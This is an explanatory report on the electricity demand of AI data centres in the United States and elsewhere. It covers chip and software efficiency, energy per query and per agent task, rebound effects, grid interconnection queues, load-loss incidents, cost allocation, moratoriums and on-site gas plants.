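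Forecasters have mostly been revising upwards. Inside Climate News reports that in July 2026 BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 by 83%, to 194 GW, six months after its previous forecast. The outlet's reporter called the resulting share of national growth "insane" and doubted that AI companies had a working business model. Such a large change in six months makes the forecast weak evidence about 2035, even if the revision is in the right direction.

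## What gains in efficiency do to energy demand

Forecasts of AI's electricity use differ partly because they assume different gains in efficiency, and "efficiency" covers three separate things. Chips can do more calculations with each joule (the energy of one watt for one second). Better models and software can do the same task with fewer calculations. Buildings can lose less electricity to cooling and conversion. Together with the number of tasks, they give the total:

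**energy = tasks × calculations per task ÷ calculations per joule × PUE**

PUE, the factor for cooling and electrical losses, would be 1.0 in a building that had none.

### How fast each kind is improving

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate of improvement that doubles a chip's calculations per joule about every two years. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The IEA puts the average efficiency gain over the past decade at 30–40% a year and finds that it is gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink.

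Software improvements have halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of ability roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, of threefold and fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the fourfold figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the threefold figure is inferred from prices.

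Buildings offer the smallest remaining efficiency gains. According to the IEA, the best large sites have a PUE (total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use) of 1.1–1.2, and older ones 1.5–1.7. Moving work from a building at 1.6 to one at 1.2 saves a quarter of the electricity, but going from 1.2 to the ideal of 1.0 would save only a sixth of the remainder. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the big AI companies start out in efficient buildings. Moving work out of inefficient server rooms held down electricity use in the 2010s, but these companies can't repeat that saving.

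Better chips and training methods together give a gain of about fourfold a year (1.4 × 2.8), well short of the tenfold yearly fall in energy per task that the IEA reports. Much of the rest comes from how companies run finished models, mainly from serving many users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. To produce each token (a word fragment), the rack has to read about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds for one user or several hundred. In the idealised calculation, the rack spends 0.87 milliseconds on each token with one user and 0.0015 milliseconds with 870. Beyond that point the processors are fully busy, so adding users saves no more time per token.

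Systems built for agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, have lately improved faster than the chips' ratings suggest. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the older H200. That is NVIDIA's best case, on one model, but Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute grew 2.6-fold.

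All these rates apply to a fixed task, but companies rarely keep the task fixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025. A tenfold fall over the next year would have cut that to about 0.03 Wh, yet Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot in July 2026. His figure includes some of the energy used to develop the model, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but it fits his view that larger models have more than offset the energy savings.

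### From compute to power

Compute is already a count of calculations, so software gains drop out of the formula when compute is the starting point. If PUE stays the same, what remains is:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in calculations per joule**

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew by an average of 4.12-fold a year and its power use by 3.08-fold, so its calculations per joule grew about 1.34-fold a year (4.12 ÷ 3.08). Without that gain, its compute at the end of 2025 would have needed 3.4 GW instead of 1.9 GW. To hold its power use flat, OpenAI would have needed chips whose efficiency grew about fourfold every year.

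Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power by assuming which chips OpenAI rented, so this is not independent evidence about chips. Epoch AI does note that OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16 billion in 2025, points to a similar amount of compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, also finds a 1.34-fold yearly gain in performance per watt. In the same dataset, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power twofold, which implies a 1.25-fold gain. The rate is therefore approximate even within a single dataset.

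Training a given model over a longer period reduces the power needed but not the total energy. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If calculations per joule rise by 40% a year, the energy for a run grows about 3.6-fold a year. If runs also last 25% longer each year, power grows only 2.9-fold, but energy grows at the same rate as before.

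Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a longer run that must finish by a given date has to start earlier, on worse chips. Suppose the number of calculations a dollar buys grows at a rate g. A run of length T then accumulates compute in proportion to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* puts the maximum length in this simplest model at 42.6 months, which corresponds to growth of about a third each year. Better algorithms and growing budgets also favor starting later, so the practical maximum is shorter.

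### Energy for a question and for an agent's task

Published figures for the energy used by a single use of AI range from a fraction of a watt-hour to more than 100 watt-hours, and they come from very different methods. Google measured its own service. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, modelled large, well-run systems. Epoch AI calculated the energy for inputs of different lengths, and Our World in Data reproduces its estimates. The IEA scaled up benchmark measurements of chips running an open model to estimate the energy used by an agent that calls the model four to six times. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, used the history of his own agent for *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink.

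| Task | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Company's own measurement |
| Typical query to a leading model | 0.31 Wh (middle half 0.16–0.60) | Microsoft's model |
| Query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | Epoch AI's calculation |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | Epoch AI's calculation |
| Agent's task without reasoning | 1.1 Wh, chips only | IEA, from benchmarks |
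| Agent's task with reasoning | 50 Wh, chips only | IEA, from benchmarks |
| Hausfather's median agent prompt | About 150 Wh | His usage history |

Fast Company Middle East gives Hausfather's figure as 150 kilowatt-hours, but also as 600 times the energy of a chatbot query, which is about 150 watt-hours.

A model uses much more energy when it reasons, which means writing out long intermediate steps before it answers. In the IEA's benchmarks, the chips running one 70-billion-parameter model used 0.05 Wh for a plain text answer and 7.6 Wh with reasoning switched on, about 150 times as much.

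The IEA's figures for agents count only the chips, so Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, doubles them to cover the rest of the data centre. But the benchmarks don't represent a service tuned for efficiency, and the Microsoft study found that prominent estimates with that weakness were 4 to 20 times too high. If the same error applies here, the agent's task with reasoning needs 5 to 25 Wh in total. Real tasks can also take many more than six calls, which is probably why Hausfather's figure is so much higher.

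Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, also started from real use. He derived the energy per token from published estimates for a typical query, with separate rates for new input, stored input and output, and multiplied these rates by the tokens in his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) reports Couch's finding that a day of heavy use takes as much energy as about 4,400 typical queries. At 0.3 Wh each, that is 1.3 kWh, about one run of a dishwasher. Couch had no access to the servers, so he could not measure the per-token rates directly, and any error in them affects his total.

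Agents also tend to use more energy per token. The earlier text in a long task takes up the rack's memory and processing time, so the rack can serve fewer users at once. In Epoch AI's example, the processors are fully busy with 870 users when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but with only 130 users when each request has 25,000.

### Why total use still rises

ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about a billion in June 2026. Growth in ordinary chat has a limit, because someone has to read the answers. The IEA calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents remove that limit, since they can keep working while nobody is watching. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the world's capacity to produce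 them grows 3.4-fold. Tokens are an imperfect measure of energy use, because small models produce many of them with little energy.

Chat and agents account for little of the electricity that AI used in 2025. Ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use 3.65 TWh a year at 1 Wh each, which is a generous estimate. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres. Ritchie's example of a heavy agent user runs 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh. If all of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers did this every day, they would use about 26 TWh a year, or 17% of the total, but far fewer were heavy users in 2025.

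Companies do not disclose where the rest goes. Some goes to research. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs. Ritchie suspects that much of it goes to AI that people barely notice, such as search summaries, advertising and social media feeds. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use support this. The five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta alone devoted a large share of its chips to choosing posts and advertisements. Agents therefore explain the capacity companies are now building better than they explain the electricity those companies have already used.

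### Whether efficiency itself raises demand

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power found more uses. Economists now call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound effect:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

Suppose that a service uses 100 units of energy and an improvement halves the energy per task, for an expected saving of 50 units. If customers then request 40% more tasks, the service uses 70 units and saves only 30. The rebound, which is the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 40%. If customers instead request two and a half times as many tasks as before, the service uses 125 units and the rebound is 150%. Greater efficiency increases energy use only when the rebound exceeds 100%, and this increase is what people usually mean by the Jevons paradox.

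More efficient chips are unlikely to raise total energy use through electricity savings alone, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion. That is about $6 billion a year if the servers and networks last five years and the rest lasts 15. Electricity adds roughly $1.4 billion a year, so halving the electricity used per task would make each task only about 10% cheaper. Customers would have to double their use in response just to return energy use to its original level.

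Software gains are more likely to have this effect, because they free up chips as well as save power. If a better method halves the chip time and energy that a task needs, the price of the task can also halve, and total energy use rises if customers then more than double the number of tasks they run. Economists call this a price elasticity of demand greater than one.

If a power shortage limits a company to 90 MW, and it has work for all of it, it will use 90 MW with old chips or new ones. More efficient chips let it do more computing but save no electricity, so the rebound at that site is exactly 100%, however customers respond to prices.

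To show that the industry-wide rebound exceeds 100%, a researcher would need to estimate how much energy AI would have used if efficiency had not improved. A sudden price cut on an unchanged model is a useful natural experiment. Mytton mentions a 75% cut for DeepSeek's v4 model. If an efficiency gain made such a cut possible, energy use would rise only if customers used more than four times as many tokens, not counting customers who switched from another model.

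The IEA mentions the Jevons paradox without testing for it. S&P Global's *AI won’t solve its own energy problem* (2026) asserts that efficiency is enabling much more consumption. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half, those sites did 15 times as many tasks of equal difficulty. But over the same period, models also became much more capable, investors spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies became willing to pay for coding agents. Any of these would have raised demand even if efficiency had not changed.

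Prices suggest that these other causes were important. Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% in 2026. If cheaper computing had been the main cause of the growth, that price should have fallen. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chip also does more work in an hour than before, so the price of a given task may still have fallen. But cheaper computing doesn't always lead to much more energy use. From 2010 to 2018, computing became far cheaper and data centres' electricity use hardly grew. Demand for AI has grown faster than efficiency, but the data do not establish that efficiency caused that growth.

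### How much efficiency physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**E = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit leaves one possible state where there were two, and the entropy the bit loses must go into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

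An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the gap would be about 250,000-fold and would take 37 years to close if efficiency improved by 40% a year. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle go below it, though no such machine is in practical use.

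Present chip technology will stop becoming more efficient long before it reaches Landauer's limit, because wires and transistors lose energy in ways that his formula leaves out. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that this technology could become roughly 200 times more efficient than the processors of the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, is more optimistic. S&P Global reports that the company now aims for a 10,000-fold gain in performance per watt by 2040, up from the 1,000-fold target it set in 2018. Even if the company counts from 2018, the new target requires gains of 52% a year, faster than the industry has managed so far. Some of the improvement could come from outside the transistors. The IEA expects stacked memory and optical links to reduce the energy spent on moving data,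 which is a growing share of the total. But Applied Materials sells the equipment needed for such gains, so its target is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which many people take as proof that AI could need far less energy. How efficient the brain is compared with a chip depends on how many calculations it does, which nobody can measure directly. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, within a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100. At 10¹³ the H100 is more efficient, and at 10¹⁷ the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient. The 2023 paper on AGI by 2043 put the brain's advantage at about 100,000 times, which implies that the brain does far more calculation than Carlsmith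 thought likely.

The brain's 20 watts also leave out the years a person spends learning and the rest of the body, which brings the total to about 100 watts. A body uses roughly 17.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, if it runs at the adult rate throughout. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 18,000 times as much. But one trained model can serve millions of people, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

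A person who spends an hour on a task uses about 20 Wh in the brain and 100 Wh in the whole body. Estimates for a single task done by an AI agent with reasoning range from about 5 to 150 Wh, so an agent that does an hour of human work in one task may already use no more energy than the person's body.

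## Why data centres wait for electricity

A new data centre cannot run any tasks until it has power, however little energy each task needs. In much of the United States, getting a grid connection takes years, although the country has spare electricity most of the time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for AI but lacks the means to get it to the right places.

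A grid needs enough capacity to meet peak demand, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. On the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state, 42% of capacity went unused half the time in 2024. But a grid with spare capacity may still be unable to deliver power to a particular site.

Suppose a substation gets its power over two 600 MW lines, and the homes and shops around it use 500 MW on the hottest afternoon. A developer wants to add a 300 MW data centre. With both lines working, 1,200 MW of capacity covers 800 MW of demand. But planners have to allow for the failure of one line, which would leave the other overloaded by 200 MW. The developer must therefore wait for a third line, even if the homes and shops use less than 300 MW for most of the year and distant power stations have spare power to sell.

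Utilities are also slow to build that third line because they have had little recent practice. The consultant Rob Gramlich attributes this to about 25 years in which demand for power hardly grew (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

Generating capacity is lacking as well as lines. PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. ERCOT forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028. Works in Progress therefore overstates its case a little, though these shortages arise partly because new power stations also have to wait for connections.

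### One request from application to switch-on

The procedure is roughly the same on every major US grid. For a data centre it has six steps:

1. The developer applies, pays a fee and usually has to prove that it controls the land.
2. Engineers add the data centre to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload.
3. They estimate the cost of upgrades to prevent this, and the developer decides whether to continue.
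4. In a second study, they work out how to connect the site physically and give another estimate.
5. The developer signs a connection agreement and commits money.
6. The utility builds the upgrades and switches on the supply.

Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the third step. Each withdrawal can disrupt the plans of developers further back in the queue. For example, if developer A's project needs a new $200 million line, engineers add that line to their model before they study developer B, and may find that B needs only $20 million of upgrades. If A then withdraws, nobody builds the line, so the engineers have to repeat B's study, and B's bill may be much higher. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

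Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000, most of them for power plants. At that rate, the chance that three projects in front of a newcomer all go ahead is 0.28³, or about 2%. Not every withdrawal affects every later project, but few developers can rely on their first study.

Queues with low fees and a first-come, first-served rule also attract speculative requests. Those requests lengthen the wait, which gives other developers a reason to apply early and in several places. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, on the theory that developers know best whether their projects are likely to succeed. An auction would discourage speculative requests, but it would also favour AI companies over factories and other customers with less money, which may be hard to defend politically.

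Texas has chosen to study projects in groups because each new project could invalidate the studies of others that were further along (ERCOT, 2026). In June, ERCOT adopted rules for assessing all eligible large customers together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told the state senate that each project would receive a yearly allocation of power for 2028 to 2032. Developers must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300 MW site. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of building and equipping such a site, but a large sum for a land speculator with no tenant.

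### Separate queues for power plants and customers

The best-known figures on waiting times are for power plants. The median time from requesting a grid connection to operating rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years, or about 58 months, for plants that started up in the first half of 2026. That is shorter than the 5.5 years it gives for comparison, but slightly longer than the 2023 median.

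Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that this queue shrank from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Much of the decline came from withdrawals. Only 13% of the capacity that joined between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025.

Data centres join a separate queue for large customers, so none of these figures measures how long they wait. In Texas, that queue held 143.5 GW of data centres in October 2025. By June 2026 it had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, so their total had roughly tripled in eight months. The state's record demand, set on 22 July 2026, is 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Texas's queue for power plants and batteries is almost the same size, at 463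 GW, so the two are easy to confuse.

Most of the customer queue is at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown for April 2026, when the total was 446 GW:

| Stage | Demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
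| Approved to switch on, but not yet running | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

In September ERCOT sorted the projects more strictly. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT excluded 302 GW from Batch Zero and provisionally placed 66 GW in the top tier, where projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. Another 128 GW must compete for whatever the grid can support. The top tier alone equals 73% of the state's record demand, so the queue would be a serious problem even without speculative projects.

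### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Developers with a signed agreement may still have to wait for equipment. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, published by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, puts the wait for a large power transformer at 128–144 weeks. Switchgear, the equipment that controls circuits and cuts off faults, takes 45–80 weeks. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a transformer ordered on the first day of construction may arrive one to two years after the building is finished. Experienced developers order much earlier, sometimes before they know whether their project will be approved for a grid connection.

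Developers who plan their own gas plants face waits of several years for turbines. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the case of OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico. The site's permit application listed 34 turbines of two models, with the mix to depend on what was for sale. In April 2026 the developers gave up on turbines and applied to use fuel cells, but these also need gas, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. The analysts now expect the site to get its first power in 2029, whereas Epoch AI's list of future sites has it at 1,750 MW in 2028.

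### When data centres drop off the grid

Grid operators also worry about how data centres behave once connected. The standard example is in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection cleared each one correctly. But data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own batteries and generators.

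Many of the data centres used a control that counts voltage disturbances. If it detects three within a minute, it moves the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third fault came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

A sudden loss of demand can cause problems even for a grid that is short of power, because generation has to match demand from second to second. The frequency and voltage both rise, and a large enough rise can damage equipment or make other machines disconnect. In 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and operators soon brought the voltage down.

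In February 2025, data centres in Virginia again dropped about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia and data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected, according to PJM. The lost load raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect and brought the total to about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's system at the time. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and customers suffered no serious disruption.

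Engineers disagree about the cause of such events. The trade magazine POWER argues that the 2024 event happened because nobody had coordinated the data centres' counters with the utility's automatic switches, not because the equipment was too sensitive. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres in the 2026 event were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Both may be right, since PJM's preliminary account of the 2026 event describes one line fault, which would not have triggered a counter set to three. Better coordination could therefore have prevented most of the 2024 loss, but preventing another event like the one in 2026 probably requires data centres to tolerate larger voltage changes.

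AI training also makes electricity demand fluctuate sharply, because thousands of chips start and pause together. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports a NERC paper's warning that demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts in an instant and, at worst, set off cascading blackouts. Swings that repeat near the natural frequency of a generator's shaft can also cause growing vibrations that damage it.

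After finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks, NERC issued an alert in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. The alert listed seven actions, including collecting a model of each data centre's electrical behaviour and studying what would happen if many stopped drawing power at the same time. The companies had to report their progress but did not have to take the actions. In July federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Rules on how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate will follow in 2027.

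These concerns already affect which projects get connected. ERCOT removed 47 projects, with about 20 GW of demand, from Batch Zero because their developers had not supplied an electrical model by the July deadline.

### Who pays for the extra demand

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling energy. All plants in the same area receive the same price, so a small shortage can greatly increase the total bill by raising the payment to every plant. For example, 100 GW at $30 per kilowatt costs $3 billion. If a 3% rise in demand pushes the price to $100, the bill rises to $10.3 billion.

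PJM's auction bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025. Works in Progress blames the slow queue for power plants, and says the auction would have cost 63% less if just 30% of the renewable projects in the queue had been running. That would have been about $5.4 billion, still more than twice the previous bill.

This calculation does not rule out data centres as a cause of the price increase. When supply is tight, either slightly more power plants or slightly fewer data centres would bring the price down sharply. One analyst can therefore attribute most of the increase to the queue and another can attribute most of it to data centres without contradiction, because the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

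Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area of California and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth (described in Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% to the bill if the utility passed it on in full.

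Feng and You also found that, across four grids, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth, and everyone else paid the other $5.13 billion. A fairer split would not necessarily slow construction, since AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity. Texas has proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities. S&P Global (2026) reports that in April, governors from both parties urged PJM to shield ordinary customers from data-centre costs.

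### Moratoriums and the November votes

By May 2026, American legislators and local officials had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums on data centres, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, which covers a report by Bloom Energy. In the report, Bloom Energy calls access to power the biggest constraint on data centres and finds that over 60% of developers plan to generate their own if the grid is unavailable. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells for on-site power, so its survey needs support from sources with less to gain.

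In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that moratoriums on data centres had little effect because they mostly covered places where hardly anyone was building. Developers had planned less than 5 MW of capacity in Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed. Four Indiana counties with no data centres had also enacted moratoriums.

S&P Global expects data centres in Texas to need 13.5 GW in 2026, more than in any other state except Virginia. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects in the queue, and ERCOT suspended Batch Zero and all approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. At that point, 17 large customers, mostly data centres, had passed every other check, so only a political decision kept them from connecting. Utility Dive (2026) puts their eventual demand at 6.6 GW, building up over about five years.

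The state resumed environmental permits for data centres in November, but at the end of the month there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT expects to finish the audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). It has also said it will miss its April 2027 date for the Batch Zero study.

Texas may pause data centre permits again. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. She takes office in January.

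Voters elsewhere also rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Towns that hold such votes probably have unusually controversial projects, so surveys are a better guide to national opinion. In a University of Pennsylvania survey last summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

### How many projects are late

The most quoted figures on delays come from Sightline Climate, a market research firm. Of 110 data centres due to open in 2025, 26% were late and the developers of another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). For 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30–50% of the 16 GW of capacity due worldwide would be delayed beyond the end of the year. Only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction.

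The forecast implies fast growth, although news outlets treated it as a sign that the boom was faltering. If 30–50% of 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW still opens on time. In 2025, a record year, nearly 6 GW opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Sightline's numbers also do not seem to fit together. If only 5 GW was under construction early in the year and a large site takes 12 to 18 months to build, it is hard to see how 8 GW could open by December. Knuhtsen and colleagues say this is because Sightline's count of sites under construction is several times too low, and that satellite images show the two largest companies alone building more than 5 GW. They sell a competing dataset, so they have a motive to find fault, but the chip figures also suggest that Sightline misses a lot. If AI capacity roughly doubled to 30 GW in 2025, it grew by about 15 GW that year.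 Some of the new chips went into existing buildings, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

Sightline's forecast can't be checked against a final count until 2026 is over, and Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI capacity this December is too uncertain to test it. By June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had changed their own forecasts for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the sites that the largest North American companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented space. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue has more than doubled in a year, which would be surprising if half of its customers' new buildings had no power. Sightline's forecast may still be right about announced projects, many of which never had financing or equipment.

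Some delays come from construction rather than the grid. One developer in New Jersey planned to finish a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but it took 10 or 11. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems also took longer than planned.

Connection delays may become clearer in later years. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that American developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, about half the earlier pace. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of projects to miss the one- to two-year schedule that companies hope for.

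Europe has similar problems. TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions* reports that expanding transmission takes eight years or more in Northern Virginia and a comparable time in Britain and Germany. The property firm Savills, quoted by ITPro, counted 850 MW of new data-centre capacity across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first part of 2026, 11% less than in the same period of 2025. The war in the Gulf may have caused some of the decline.

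## How developers get power without waiting for the grid

Developers who cannot wait years for a grid connection can try to pay more to get power sooner. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so developers can afford far more than the normal price.

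An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or 1.75 kW including overhead. If it averages 70% of that, it uses about 10,700 kWh a year, which costs a little over $1,000 at 10 cents per kWh. Renting the chip at $1.75 an hour costs over $15,000 a year, so electricity makes up about 7% of the rent.

Electricity is a larger share of the cost for a whole site. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $6 billion a year to build and equip, and its electricity costs $1.4 billion a year at the average US price, though large customers usually pay less than the average.

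| Electricity price | One H100, rented for a year | 1 GW site, total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $15,000 | $7.4 billion |
| Doubled | $16,000 (+7%) | $8.8 billion (+19%) |
| Tripled | $17,000 (+13%) | $10.2 billion (+38%) |

A 38% increase is significant, but a delay can cost more. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that a company renting out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Paying triple for electricity for almost four years would cost about as much as losing one year of that revenue. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for expensive power, because a developer who expects a delay can postpone buying chips.

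In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) go much further. They estimate that a power plant for a 1 GW site costs about $5 billion, and that a leading AI company could earn this back in 20 days by selling its models' output. Their figure of $100 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt can apply only to chips used entirely to serve paying customers, but AI companies use many of their chips for research. If the site earned $10–12 billion a year, it would take about five months to earn back the cost of the plant. Both papers come from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market.

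### Gas plants beside the data centre

An on-site power plant is "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the point where the site connects to the grid. Some sites with their own plant have no grid connection. Others use the plant until they are connected to the grid, then keep it as a backup.

Elon Musk's company xAI made the approach famous in Memphis. It rented 16 MW truck-mounted gas turbines, added 34 truck-mounted engines, and had a cluster of 100,000 chips running within four months. Renting let it avoid the queue for new turbines.

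For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state classed the turbines as "temporary" equipment, which let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 its permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. In *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (Roberts, 2026), Princeton energy researcher Jesse Jenkins says that xAI broke federal pollution rules and the government chose not to enforce them. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, near the first Memphis site after the turbines arrived.

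Pollution limits also affect how developers design these plants. A simple gas plant faces a much longer federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year. At a well-controlled rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, a 250 MW plant running all year emits about 241 tons, so a gigawatt plant would far exceed the threshold. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico split their plant in two. They asked to cap one half at 248.9 tons, although its equipment could emit 521. State officials said they could not enforce a cap so close to the threshold.

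The developers then chose fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings anyway.

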